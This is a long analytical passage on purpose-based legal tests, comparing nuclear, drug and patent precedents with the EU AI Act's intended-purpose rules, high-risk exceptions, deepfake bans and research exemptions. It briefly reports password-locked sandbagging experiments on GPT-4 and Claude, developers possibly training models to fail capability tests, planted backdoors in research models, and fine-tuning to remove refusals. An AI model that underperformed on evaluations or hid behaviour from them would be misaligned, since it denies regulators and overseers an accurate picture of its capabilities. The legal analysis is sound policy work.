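For a time, international law treated a nuclear explosion differently if its purpose was peaceful. From the late 1950s, American engineers investigated whether nuclear explosives could dig harbours or release natural gas from rock. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 explosions for civilian purposes, some of them to put out fires at gas wells. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised countries without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, but barred them from making any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, because a device that can dig a harbour can also be used as a weapon.

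India did not join the treaty. In May 1974 it exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, and the countries that exported nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the project, said that the device had been a bomb. Measurements of the explosion could not have shown in 1974 whether the device was meant as a bomb, because the physics would have been the same either way.

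In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but either country could then have described a larger test as civil engineering. Their 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions removed that option by setting the same limit for any single explosion.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 dropped the distinction between peaceful and military nuclear explosions and banned both. China argued for a peaceful exception until the last months of the negotiations. Under the final text, a later conference can consider one, but only if no member objects, and any amendment must rule out military benefits. The treaty has not come into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. But its network of seismic and other sensors already operates, and it detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea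 announced between 2006 and 2017. Identifying these tests as explosions the treaty prohibits did not require establishing North Korea's motives.

Even this activity test has an unclear boundary. The United States reads the ban as covering any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. In 2019 a senior US intelligence official said that Russia was probably not observing that standard. Very small explosions are hard to detect from a distance.

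Governments also lost few benefits under the ban. By the 1990s few of them still wanted to use nuclear explosives for engineering, partly because of the radioactivity and partly because ordinary methods did the same work. Governments would lose far more from a similar ban on large AI training runs, because many of the products and scientific uses they want to keep depend on those runs.

### Sales claims and university research

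Under US law, whether an object is a medical device depends partly on whether its maker intends it for uses such as diagnosing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. Officials can infer this intent from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which it is sold.

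The law defines drugs in a similar way. In 1969, a federal appeals court held that a face lotion was a drug because its advertising promised a face lift without surgery. The lotion consisted mostly of water and a protein from cattle, and it would have been a cosmetic if its advertising had been more modest.

Advertising is good evidence because a company can't easily hide a product's purpose from the people it wants to buy it. Purpose is harder to prove when a company makes no claims about its product. In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug, relying partly on internal documents about how manufacturers controlled nicotine. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency power over tobacco, and left open whether this evidence proved intent. In 2021 the FDA amended its rules to make clear that a company does not intend an unapproved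 use merely because it knows that doctors use its product that way. This protects companies from liability for other people's choices, but it also lets a company benefit from a use that it never mentions.

American patent courts have read purpose much more strictly. The physicist John Madey ran a laser laboratory at Duke University and owned patents covering some of its equipment. After Duke removed him as director and he resigned, the university kept using the equipment, and he sued. Duke relied on an old defence for experimental use. In *Madey v. Duke* (2002), the federal appeals court for patent cases held that the defence covers only acts done for amusement, idle curiosity or strictly philosophical inquiry. Duke's non-profit status did not settle the matter, because its research served the university's business of educating students and attracting grants and staff. The court also held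 that Duke had to prove the defence and that the lower court had wrongly put the burden on Madey.

The judges in the whaling case treated mixed motives very differently from the court in *Madey*. Under the whaling test, a university that hopes to win grants still has a research purpose if the research alone justifies what it does. Under *Madey*, the university's institutional interest can defeat the defence. Research at an AI company nearly always serves the company's business, so it would nearly always fail the *Madey* test, though it could pass the whaling test. The *Madey* test is easier to enforce because a court only has to look at the defendant's business, but it excludes most university research and so gives science very little protection.

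### The same questions about a training run

Some of these methods would work on the fine-tuned security model. Suppose the company says it trained the copy to measure how much harm an attacker could do with it. An inspector could compare the amount of fine-tuning with what a plausible attacker could afford. Weeks spent making the copy's answers polite and concise would be hard to explain as part of a worst-case test. The inspector could also ask for the results and check whether the company had deleted the copy afterwards. A company that had used fifty times any likely attacker's budget, written nothing up and kept the copy would be in roughly the same position as Japan.

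The scale of the largest training runs is weaker evidence of purpose than the scale of a whale catch. A statistician can calculate how many whales a study needs to detect a change of a given size with a given accuracy, so a judge can tell when a catch target needs more explanation. No comparable formula gives the number of operations that AI research needs. A scientist who studies how a model's abilities grow with training compute has an honest reason to train the largest model the budget allows.

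The quantity of a chemical is evidence of its purpose because people use chemicals up. A laboratory needs milligrams of a nerve agent, while an army needs tonnes. One copy of a model's weights is enough for either. The total computation for running the model grows with use, so it may be better evidence of purpose than the number of copies, but inspectors can observe it only once use has begun.

Publications are also less reliable evidence of purpose in AI. The Court could reasonably expect papers from a whale study, but a company that has measured how well its model breaks into computers may have good reason to withhold the details. A company that was quietly building a product would also have reason to withhold them. The law could require a confidential report to the regulator instead, but officials would then have to judge the work with little help from outside scientists.

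The Court also had several seasons of catches to compare with the plan, and an earlier programme to compare with both, whereas a training run may happen once and finish within weeks. A regulator could look at a developer's whole record of supposed research projects and notice, for example, that most had become products. That would help it judge the next claim, but it would come too late for the earlier models.

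The burden of proof is the easiest part to transfer to AI, because it doesn't depend on the regulated activities being physically alike. The whaling judges expected Japan to explain its permits, the chemical treaty starts from prohibition, and Duke had to prove its own defence. In US device cases, by contrast, the government generally has to prove the intended use. An AI law could require a developer claiming an exemption to explain in advance why the run needs its size, data and duration, and could deny the exemption if the explanation had gaps. Judge Owada's objection would then apply to many developers with far fewer resources than a national government. Many university groups, unlike large companies, can't pay lawyers to write a coherent research plan.

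## Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on providers to state what their AI systems are for. A provider is whoever develops a system and brings it to market under their own name, and the stated purpose largely determines the provider's legal duties. The Act's purpose tests mainly classify AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than the training runs behind them. Declaring a purpose is less of a burden for companies that sell software than for a university laboratory, because the companies already tell customers what their software does.

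### Sorting systems by declared use

Apart from outright bans, the Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make sure that people can oversee the system. A system can be high-risk because of its connection to a product that already falls under EU safety law, such as a lift or a toy, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The annex names particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. These uses include choosing between job applicants and scoring people's credit.

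Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. This is close to a test of stated purpose. An internal email in which a manager hopes that recruiters will buy the product probably falls outside the definition, even if it shows the provider's real aim. So does reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines separately.

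The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out how the Commission interprets these provisions. It published them on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It appears not to have done so by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

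The duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. No authority has yet had to enforce this part of the Act, so its critics and defenders base their arguments on its text.

There is a good case for sorting systems by declared use. A program that ranks songs and one that ranks job applicants may use the same method, but only the second can keep someone from getting a job. The provider also has to classify the system before selling it, so the law can apply before anyone is harmed. The main evidence of the declared use is what the provider tells its customers, as it often is for medical devices in the US.

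In some of the European Commission's examples, whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. Software that detects money laundering is not a high-risk law-enforcement system if an accounting firm runs it to meet the firm's own legal obligations, but it could be if the police had delegated the work to the firm. In other examples, an inspector would hardly need to ask about purpose. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph is not high-risk, but it becomes so if it also searches for the face in a criminal database. Anyone with access to the software could check which comparisons it makes.

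### Four exceptions, which providers apply to themselves

Article 6(3) lets a system on the Annex III list escape the high-risk duties if the provider intends it for one of four limited jobs:

- performing a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
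- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates their personal data to judge things such as their reliability or performance at work.

The exceptions are narrow under the draft guidelines. Software that scans visa applications, sorts the pages into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates can qualify. It can't if it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because that begins to assess the case. A tool for benefits officers can qualify if it looks up the relevant law, but not if it recommends a decision. A tool that checks hiring decisions for inconsistency might qualify, unless it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling.

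The exceptions refer to what the provider intends, but these examples depend on what the software produces. An inspector could run the visa program on sample files and see whether it ranks them. This makes the exceptions easier to enforce than the declared use that puts a system on the list.

The provider decides whether an exception applies. It must record its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale, can ask for those reasons, reclassify the system and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system in order to circumvent the rules. This fine raises a second question about purpose, because the authority must establish why the provider got the classification wrong. If AI providers are like the British firms that claimed tax relief for research,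 most mistakes will be careless rather than deliberate, and the fine will rarely apply.

### When someone else changes the purpose

A system's purpose can change after its provider has sold it. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider, and takes over the duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

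Suppose a recruitment agency buys a general office assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants, a use its maker never offered. The agency becomes the system's provider and takes on a provider's duties. The maker is no longer the provider but must help the agency. Under the Act as amended in July, that help includes technical documents, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing.

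The maker owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The agency would then have all the duties but little of the information it needs to meet them, since it did not train the model and may never have seen the training data. That may be acceptable, because the agency ought to choose another product. But it also means that the maker can avoid a legal duty by including a sentence in its documents, even if it expects many customers to ignore that sentence.

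### Products with no single purpose

The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI by the risk of its uses. This suits a credit-scoring program, which has one use, but is much harder to apply to a large language model, which can draft a contract, mark an essay and shortlist job applicants without any change to its weights. The model's developer can truthfully say that it has no particular use in mind, while the company that chooses a use may know little about how the model works.

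The EU's legislators responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose AI models while the proposal was under negotiation. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated) describes one scheme that regulates systems according to their risks and another that regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, however anyone plans to use the model. Developers have further duties for models with systemic risk, and exceeding the Act's compute threshold is one way a model can fall into that category.

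This did not settle how to treat a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot built on one of these models. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended and the system as high-risk, particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. One could instead read Article 3(12) to mean that recruitment and education are not intended purposes if the provider never mentions them. Under the guidelines, an exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

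In effect, the Commission proposes to replace stated purpose with a form of objective purpose. As in the whaling case, gaps in the explanation would count against the party giving it. A provider could no longer avoid the high-risk category by being vague, which would otherwise be the easiest way to do so.

The legal objection is that the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified, and a provider that says nothing about a use has not specified it. The Commission's draft also relies on foreseeability, although the Act treats foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose, so a provider could argue that the Commission has merged two ideas the legislators kept separate. The Commission could answer that advertising a product for everything specifies a very wide use. The Court of Justice might accept either argument.

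Even if the Commission is right, the same chatbot could be high-risk when one company sells it and not when another does. The first company says that its product can help with any task, so its chatbot is high-risk. The second excludes every Annex III use in its manual, contracts and advertising, and gives no examples that suggest otherwise, so its chatbot is not. Customers of both could still use the chatbot to shortlist job applicants. The second company has at least warned its customers, and a customer who ignores the warning takes on the provider's duties. But this would do little for an applicant whom the chatbot rejected unless an authority noticed how the customer was using it.

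### Several modules, one decision

A provider could also try to divide a high-risk task into harmless pieces. For example, a hiring product might have one module that turns CVs into a table, another that checks each row against the job advertisement, and a third that writes a short note for the manager. The provider might claim an exception for each module, calling the first a procedural task and the other two preparatory tasks.

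The European Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one where they have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about an individual. An exception that would cover one module on its own then no longer applies. The draft treats agentic systems, in which AI programs carry out linked steps with little human direction, the same way. A procedural module can keep its exception if it is genuinely separable and doesn't shape the decision.

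This is sensible, and an inspector can test it by tracing which modules use the outputs of others. It works best when one company supplies all the modules. If a customer combines products from three suppliers, none of whom offered them for hiring, the customer has probably changed the products' purpose and become the provider. The hardest case is an AI agent that picks its own tools while it works, because the combination may have no declared purpose and may exist for only a few minutes.

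### Where consequences count as well as intent

For regulated products, high-risk classification doesn't depend only on the provider's intentions. A system can be high-risk if it is a "safety component" of a product that must undergo a third-party assessment under safety law. Article 3(14) defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property.

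The European Commission calls the first test intent-based and the second based on consequences and risk. The main evidence for the first is the instructions, technical documentation and promotional material, which the provider largely controls. For the second, an authority looks at the system's architecture and how it can fail, which stay the same whatever the component is called.

One of the Commission's examples is software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is still a safety component if a fault could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Software that only schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill. Lane assistance could likewise be a safety component even if its provider describes it as a way to make driving more pleasant,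 because it could steer a car into a collision.

In July the European Union rewrote these provisions to exclude ordinary conveniences. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar purposes, in aspects unrelated to safety, don't count as safety components. But the amendment restores the consequence test for these systems, so they do count if their failure would endanger health and safety. That clause leaves out property, which the definition includes, so on a literal reading an efficiency program that could wreck a machine without hurting anyone might no longer count.

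Whether the fine-tuned security model counts as a safety component depends partly on its setting. A recital to the Act excludes components meant solely for cyber-security from the safety components of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. The draft guidelines do not extend this exclusion to regulated products. The model could therefore count as a safety component if the company sold it to protect a lift's controls and the model's failure could injure someone.

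The Annex III list has no general consequence test of this kind. A hiring tool is high-risk because of its intended use, not because an error could ruin someone's career. Such a test would be difficult to add because almost any software that informs a decision could harm somebody if it were wrong, whereas engineers can trace how a gas burner fails.

### Ways into a lighter category

Besides the research exemptions, Yew and colleagues describe ways a firm might remain covered by the Act but move into a category with fewer duties. The 2026 guidelines address some of these better than others.

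A firm could sell a system for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education, and so reach the same pupils with lighter duties. The Commission's approach to broad marketing would prevent this if the firm offers a working product, because a general presentation includes education unless the provider rules it out. The approach is less effective if the firm supplies only the model and a smaller company builds the classroom product. The duties then fall on the smaller company, which has less money and knows less about the model.

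A provider could instead define its product's intended use very narrowly. This reduces what it has to test, and customers who use the product for anything else may become providers themselves. Yew and colleagues compare this to data-protection law, under which Microsoft has argued that schools, rather than the company, must tell pupils what happens to their data. The guidelines would apply to a provider whose marketing contradicts its narrow description, but not to one that describes its product narrowly throughout. This is partly deliberate, since the Act calls for clear limits from providers and it would make little sense to penalise them for setting some.

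Customers could use a similar strategy. A company that uses a high-risk system takes on a provider's duties if it makes a "substantial modification" to it. Yew and colleagues suggest that the company might steer the model with carefully written prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had not modified the system much, even if the effect was the same. This gap exists because the test is based on technical change, and a purpose test partly closes it. If the customer's prompts turn an ordinary system into a hiring tool, Article 25 applies because the purpose has changed, even if the customer barely changed the model. The gap remains for systems that were high-risk from the start.

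Firms might also put a person between the software and the decision, and claim that the software only gives advice. Yew and colleagues call this a human "veneer", and point out that people tend to rely too much on such advice. The Commission says in its guidelines that human involvement does not change what a system is for, so adding it can't by itself take a system off the Annex III list. This does not settle Yew and colleagues' main concern, which is whether software that only advises a person is an AI system at all.

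Their last example concerns capability rather than purpose. Regulators may use test results to decide whether a general-purpose model has systemic risk, so a developer could choose tests on which its model does badly, or train the model to underperform. Yew and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 and Claude so that a password controlled how well the models scored. They liken this to Volkswagen's software, which reduced a car's emissions during tests. Choosing unflattering tests may be lawful, but a hidden password would be hard to explain innocently and so would be evidence of the developer's intent.

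The simplest way to avoid the high-risk rules is to launch early. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that if a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly, even though its purpose is on the high-risk list. The rules will apply to systems for public authorities by August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

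Yew and colleagues recommend that independent assessors, rather than providers, judge a system's risk, and that technical standards define the vaguer terms. They also accept that loopholes may be unavoidable in written law and sometimes lead to useful inventions. Independent assessment would help most with careless or optimistic providers. An assessor given a consistent but misleadingly narrow description would have less evidence to judge from.

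### A ban that doesn't depend on the provider's purpose

The July regulation also added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers sexual deepfakes, described in the Official Journal as realistic images, video, audio or similar material of "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or of such a person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 directive.

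Neither prohibition applies to a training run. A recital explains that providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images, and the bans begin when someone places a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. From that point, the European Union set two alternative tests for providers and one for deployers, the Act's term for those who use a system in their work:

| Who | Operative words | What an enforcer must prove |
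|---|---|---|
| Provider, by purpose | "that generation or manipulation is the intended purpose of the AI system" | The system makes the material, and the provider offers it for that use |
| Provider, by design | The output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification" | The system's design, training or features make the output predictable and repeatable, and its safeguards are inadequate |
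| Deployer | "the deployer uses the system for the purpose of generating or manipulating" the material | This user was trying to make the material |

An app advertised as able to undress anyone in a photograph clearly meets the purpose test for providers. If that were the only test, the provider could easily avoid it by advertising the app as a photo editor instead.

Consent makes the intended purpose test harder to apply. A provider may lawfully offer a tool for making intimate images of adults who have agreed to appear in them. Under the recital, the provider should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. If it doesn't, an enforcer may struggle to show that the tool was intended for making images without consent, but could use the design test instead.

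The design test does not require proof of what the provider wanted. The enforcer can run the system and see whether ordinary requests repeatedly produce the material. A single isolated result is not enough. Records of what the developer removed from the training data, and of complaints it received, would help to show that the result was foreseeable. The enforcer must also show that the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, both to prevent the output reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse. The recital lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

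Most disputes will probably be about whether the safeguards were adequate. The operative text requires measures that "reliably prevent" the output. The recital seems to set a lower standard, accepting measures in line with the state of the art that prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that blocked 99% of a million attempts would still let 10,000 through, and could be adequate under one phrase but not the other. The state of the art will also change, so a provider may need to keep improving a system that was lawful when it was released.

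Models with downloadable weights raise a further difficulty, because someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, as OpenAI did in its own safety exercise. If that is a "significant technical modification", the original provider is not responsible for what the altered model produces. The articles on the ban don't say how much modification is significant, and fine-tuning can be cheap. Under the recital, enforcers should consider how a provider released its system, including open-source releases, when they judge what corrective measures are reasonable. The recital gives no clear dividing line.

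The design test largely avoids the overreach of a general foreseeability rule because it specifies a particular kind of output and exempts providers with adequate safeguards. The same test would be much harder to write for hacking, because the instructions that help an attacker may be the ones a defender needs.

Deployers are liable only for their own purpose. A photographer who retouches portraits with a badly protected image editor does not break the ban, even if the editor accidentally produces a nude picture. This leniency is reasonable, because deployers didn't design the system and may not know how poor its safeguards are. Testers checking compliance with the ban on child abuse material may be able to rely on a defence in national law.

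The purpose of a single use is also easier to establish than the purpose of a whole product. A request for a nude picture of a named person leaves little doubt about the user's purpose, particularly if the user uploaded a photograph and tried several times. The company running the service usually holds the records of these requests, so an enforcer needs its help. If the model runs on the user's own computer, the files on that computer may be the only record.

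The deployer test covers less than its wording suggests, because the Act's definition of a deployer, as Yew and colleagues quote it, excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate at home would not count as a deployer. Prosecutors would have to rely on criminal law, which the new prohibitions leave in place. If the teenager used a commercial app, regulators could still act against its provider.

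## Exemptions for research

The EU AI Act exempts research in three places. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts development work on any AI before its release. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, leaves out models still in development. Article 2(6) is a strict purpose test, whereas Article 2(8) depends mostly on timing, so a company can rely on it while openly building a product.

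### The wording of Article 2(6)

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts an AI system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which it was "specifically developed and put into service". The system must therefore be both built for science and used for science. Recital 109 is looser, referring to people who develop *or* use models for research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the stricter wording prevails because a recital can't override an article.

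Because of the word "sole", even a minor second aim defeats the exemption, whereas the whaling judges let Japan sell the meat.

The Act doesn't define scientific research. Recital 25, which the AI Act Explorer reproduces, contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. A system that comes out of product-oriented research must comply with the Act once someone sells it or puts it into service.

The phrase "specifically developed" is hard to apply to a model with a mixed history. Suppose the company with the fine-tuned security model trained the original to sell, but made its copy only for a scientific study. If "developed" covers the model's whole history, no fine-tuned copy of a commercial model can qualify. That would exclude much academic work on large language models, because few universities can afford to train their own. If it covers only the last step, a company could turn almost any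 product into a research model by lightly fine-tuning a copy.

Pistillo finds a related ambiguity in the words "AI systems or AI models". A laboratory might put a general-purpose model, which wasn't built for science, inside software it wrote only to run its experiments. The word "or" could mean that the software is exempt on its own, but the Act doesn't settle this.

### Built for research or not, used for research or not

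Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, work through the possible combinations with medical examples:

| Built solely for research? | Used solely for research? | Example | Exempt under Article 2(6)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A university builds a system to analyse cancer images in its laboratory and never uses it on patients | Yes |
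| Yes | No | A hospital's research unit builds a lung-cancer detector, and doctors then use it in routine care | No |
| No | Yes | A university buys a company's diagnostic system and uses it only for studies | Apparently not |
| No | No | A company builds a diagnostic system and sells it to hospitals | No |

Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a research system that turns out to be commercially valuable loses its exemption retroactively, or whether nobody can ever use it outside research. For the hospital's detector, the natural answer is that the Act applies from the day doctors start to rely on it and that the earlier research stays exempt, though the hospital may have kept few records of that research.

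Meszaros and colleagues are least comfortable with how the exemption treats systems built for another purpose and then used only for research. Its wording excludes them, although a university's studies with such a system affect patients no more than if the university had built it itself. They also describe a team that starts a melanoma detector as a clinical product, then decides halfway to finish it and use it purely for research. Whether that team qualifies depends on whether "sole purpose" applies to the whole project or only to its end.

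The literal reading has some merit, because if later use were enough by itself for the exemption, a company could put a commercial system into a hospital and call the first year a study. The rule is also less harsh on the university than it looks, because the company that sold the diagnostic system has the provider's duties no matter who buys it.

### Work before release

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, whatever the developer's aims. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as a trial on hospital patients, for which the Act has separate rules.

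Pistillo regards Article 2(8) as consistent with the rest of the Act rather than as an exception to it, because the Act's duties generally begin with deployment. The article's scope is less certain. Developers plan and run small experiments, pre-train a model, and then improve it with further training. Pistillo's memo leaves open whether all of this is exempt, while Apollo Research's summary of the memo, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), places all three stages outside the Act.

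For a company that plans a release, the exclusion mostly postpones oversight. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the duties on general-purpose models, calls for developers of the riskiest models to assess them throughout their lives, including before they reach the market. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, ask whether someone must then check a trained model for compliance back to its origin, a check they consider practically impossible.

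Article 3(63) similarly excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, so the special duties for general-purpose models don't apply to them. Recital 97 adds that these activities must be the model's sole purpose. This requirement is easier to meet than the sole-purpose requirement in Article 2(6), since people usually build prototypes because they want a product.

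### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a model for months, or permanently, without releasing it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, studies the risks of advanced AI and worries especially about companies that use their best models to design the next ones. If each model speeds up work on its successor, capabilities could grow too fast for anyone outside the company, or perhaps inside it, to follow.

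Pistillo's argument that the Act covers internal use starts with the definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its staff in Dublin an internal coding assistant seems to meet that definition. The Act also applies to companies abroad if people use their systems' output in the EU. A Californian company that runs a system only in the United States might therefore come under the Act if it sends the results to its researchers in Paris.

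These arguments bring AI *systems* within the Act, but that alone has little effect, because the heaviest duties on systems apply to the high-risk categories, and the Annex III list does not mention AI research. The more important duties fall on developers of general-purpose *models* with systemic risk, and Article 2(1) applies them to companies that place models on the market. Pistillo relies on Recital 97 to argue that a company should count as having placed its model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Most serious internal use would qualify, because a model needs software, permissions and access to data before it can do much work. Without this reading, Pistillo argues, the Act would cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable models.

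The contrary reading is stronger than this suggests, because a model that helps engineers and has never been sold fits the exception in Article 3(63) quite well. Recital 97 also provides that the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service", as long as this doesn't affect people's rights. Pistillo relies on a recital here after refusing to let one loosen Article 2(6). Pistillo could answer that Recital 97 explains an article while Recital 109 contradicts one, but a company's lawyers would surely say that both add something the legislators left out of the articles. California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their models, whereas Pistillo acknowledges that the question remains open under the EU Act.

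### A model that builds its successor

Suppose a company uses model A to write code, run experiments and propose designs for model B. Article 2(8) exempts the work on B because it is development before release. Recital 25 suggests that running A is not exempt, since any system outside the science exemption that "may be used for the conduct of any research and development activity" remains subject to the Act. On this reading, A is a tool already in service, even though B is unfinished. The company might argue instead that running A is part of developing B and therefore exempt too.

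The company could fall back on Article 2(6) and claim that A does only scientific research. Pistillo would probably reject the claim because the research aims at a better product. The company's best argument may be the one about internal processes, which would depend on whether A is essential to the product. An assistant that saves engineers some typing isn't essential, but if the company couldn't build B on schedule without A, it would be hard to deny that A was. If a company hands its research over to a system gradually, the system could become essential without any single decision that an inspector could point to.

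Whether the Act covers internal use affects what regulators learn, and when. The Code of Practice treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and it requires signatories to describe how they use models to develop other models. If internal use is outside the Act, a company that uses model A to develop model B but never releases A need not tell the EU about A, and may mention it only when reporting on B.

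### Less than one tonne a year

Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, to separate scientific from product-oriented research. REACH exempts scientific research from some of its duties and defines it as experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. It defines product and process research as scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance, and this work may take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

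REACH distinguishes scientific research from product research by scale and purpose. Both criteria point to scientific research when a university makes 20 kilograms of a solvent to study how it breaks down, and to product research when a manufacturer puts 50 tonnes through a pilot plant to improve its yield. They can conflict, for example if a university needs five tonnes for an experiment unrelated to any product, and Pistillo finds nothing in REACH about which should then take priority.

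"Controlled conditions" means the laboratory has procedures to limit people's exposure to the substance, such as restricting access to qualified staff and collecting the waste. The equivalent for AI might be keeping a short list of people with access to the weights and setting a date for deleting the weights.

Pistillo's examples of scientific AI research include work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. One team planted hidden bad behaviour in models and then tested whether safety training removed it. Other researchers study the calculations inside a model. For example, OpenAI trained small models similar to GPT-2, by then long outdated, and forced most of the weights to zero so that the remaining ones were easier to interpret. Google DeepMind helped to build a model of how a fruit fly walks and flies.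 Pistillo's examples of product research are more efficient ways to use AI chips and new training methods that patch weaknesses in existing systems.

Many AI developers would call patching weaknesses safety work, but under Pistillo's reading it isn't scientific research, because it improves a product. An exemption for science therefore doesn't cover all safety research, and it covers plenty of research unrelated to safety, such as the fruit fly example.

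The comparison with chemicals has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. Some research with no product in view is very large, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, and EU data-protection law doesn't mention scale when it describes scientific research. But purpose alone doesn't draw a clear line, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product. For chemicals, a limit on weight is also a rough limit on danger, because a tonne of a toxic substance can expose more people than a gram. The number of operations in a training run is a much poorer guide to danger, because a small fine-tuning run can make a capable model much better at hacking, while a far larger run might produce a weather-forecasting model.

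### Too easy to claim

In 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, the legal scholar Liane Colonna asked in the title of a book chapter whether its research exemption was "a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage", a way for firms to choose the lighter rules. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, draw on the chapter for the point that modern research is a network of many participants, often including companies, so even honest researchers may not foresee when a project stops being science. A dishonest firm could exploit the same uncertainty, for instance by having a university partner label a project as research while the firm collected the commercial results.

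Meszaros and colleagues, like Yew and colleagues, worry that companies will develop models as research and commercialise them later. Article 2(8) weakens this argument because it already exempts development work, so a company building an ordinary product has no need to pretend to be doing science. The science label is valuable mainly to a company that wants to *use* a system now without the Act's duties, most obviously for automated AI research inside the company.

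According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations argues that AI systems "used solely for the purpose of medicines R&D" are exempt under Articles 2(6) and 2(8) of the EU AI Act. This wording omits the requirement that the system also be developed for research. Companies also do medicines research to sell medicines, so it could be considered product-oriented. The federation could reply that Recital 25 refers to product-oriented research *regarding AI systems or models*, whereas a company that uses AI to find a drug is developing a drug, and drugs have their own regulators. That seems to be a fair reading, at least for systems that the companies built for medicines research.

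According to the European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, stakeholders asked for guidance on both articles, especially for medicines and medical devices, and the Commission intended to prioritise it in 2026. The Commission appears not to have published any by early December.

### Too hard to use

Many researchers have the opposite complaint, that the exemption protects them too little. Wernick and Meding point out that Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. Machine learning researchers routinely upload their code and models to public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and leading conferences encourage it. Under the Act, a product can be placed on the market even if it is free of charge. A university team that uploads a high-risk system could therefore become its provider. The team would then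 have to manage risks and keep documentation for as long as the system exists, and could be fined up to 15 million euros for failing to do so.

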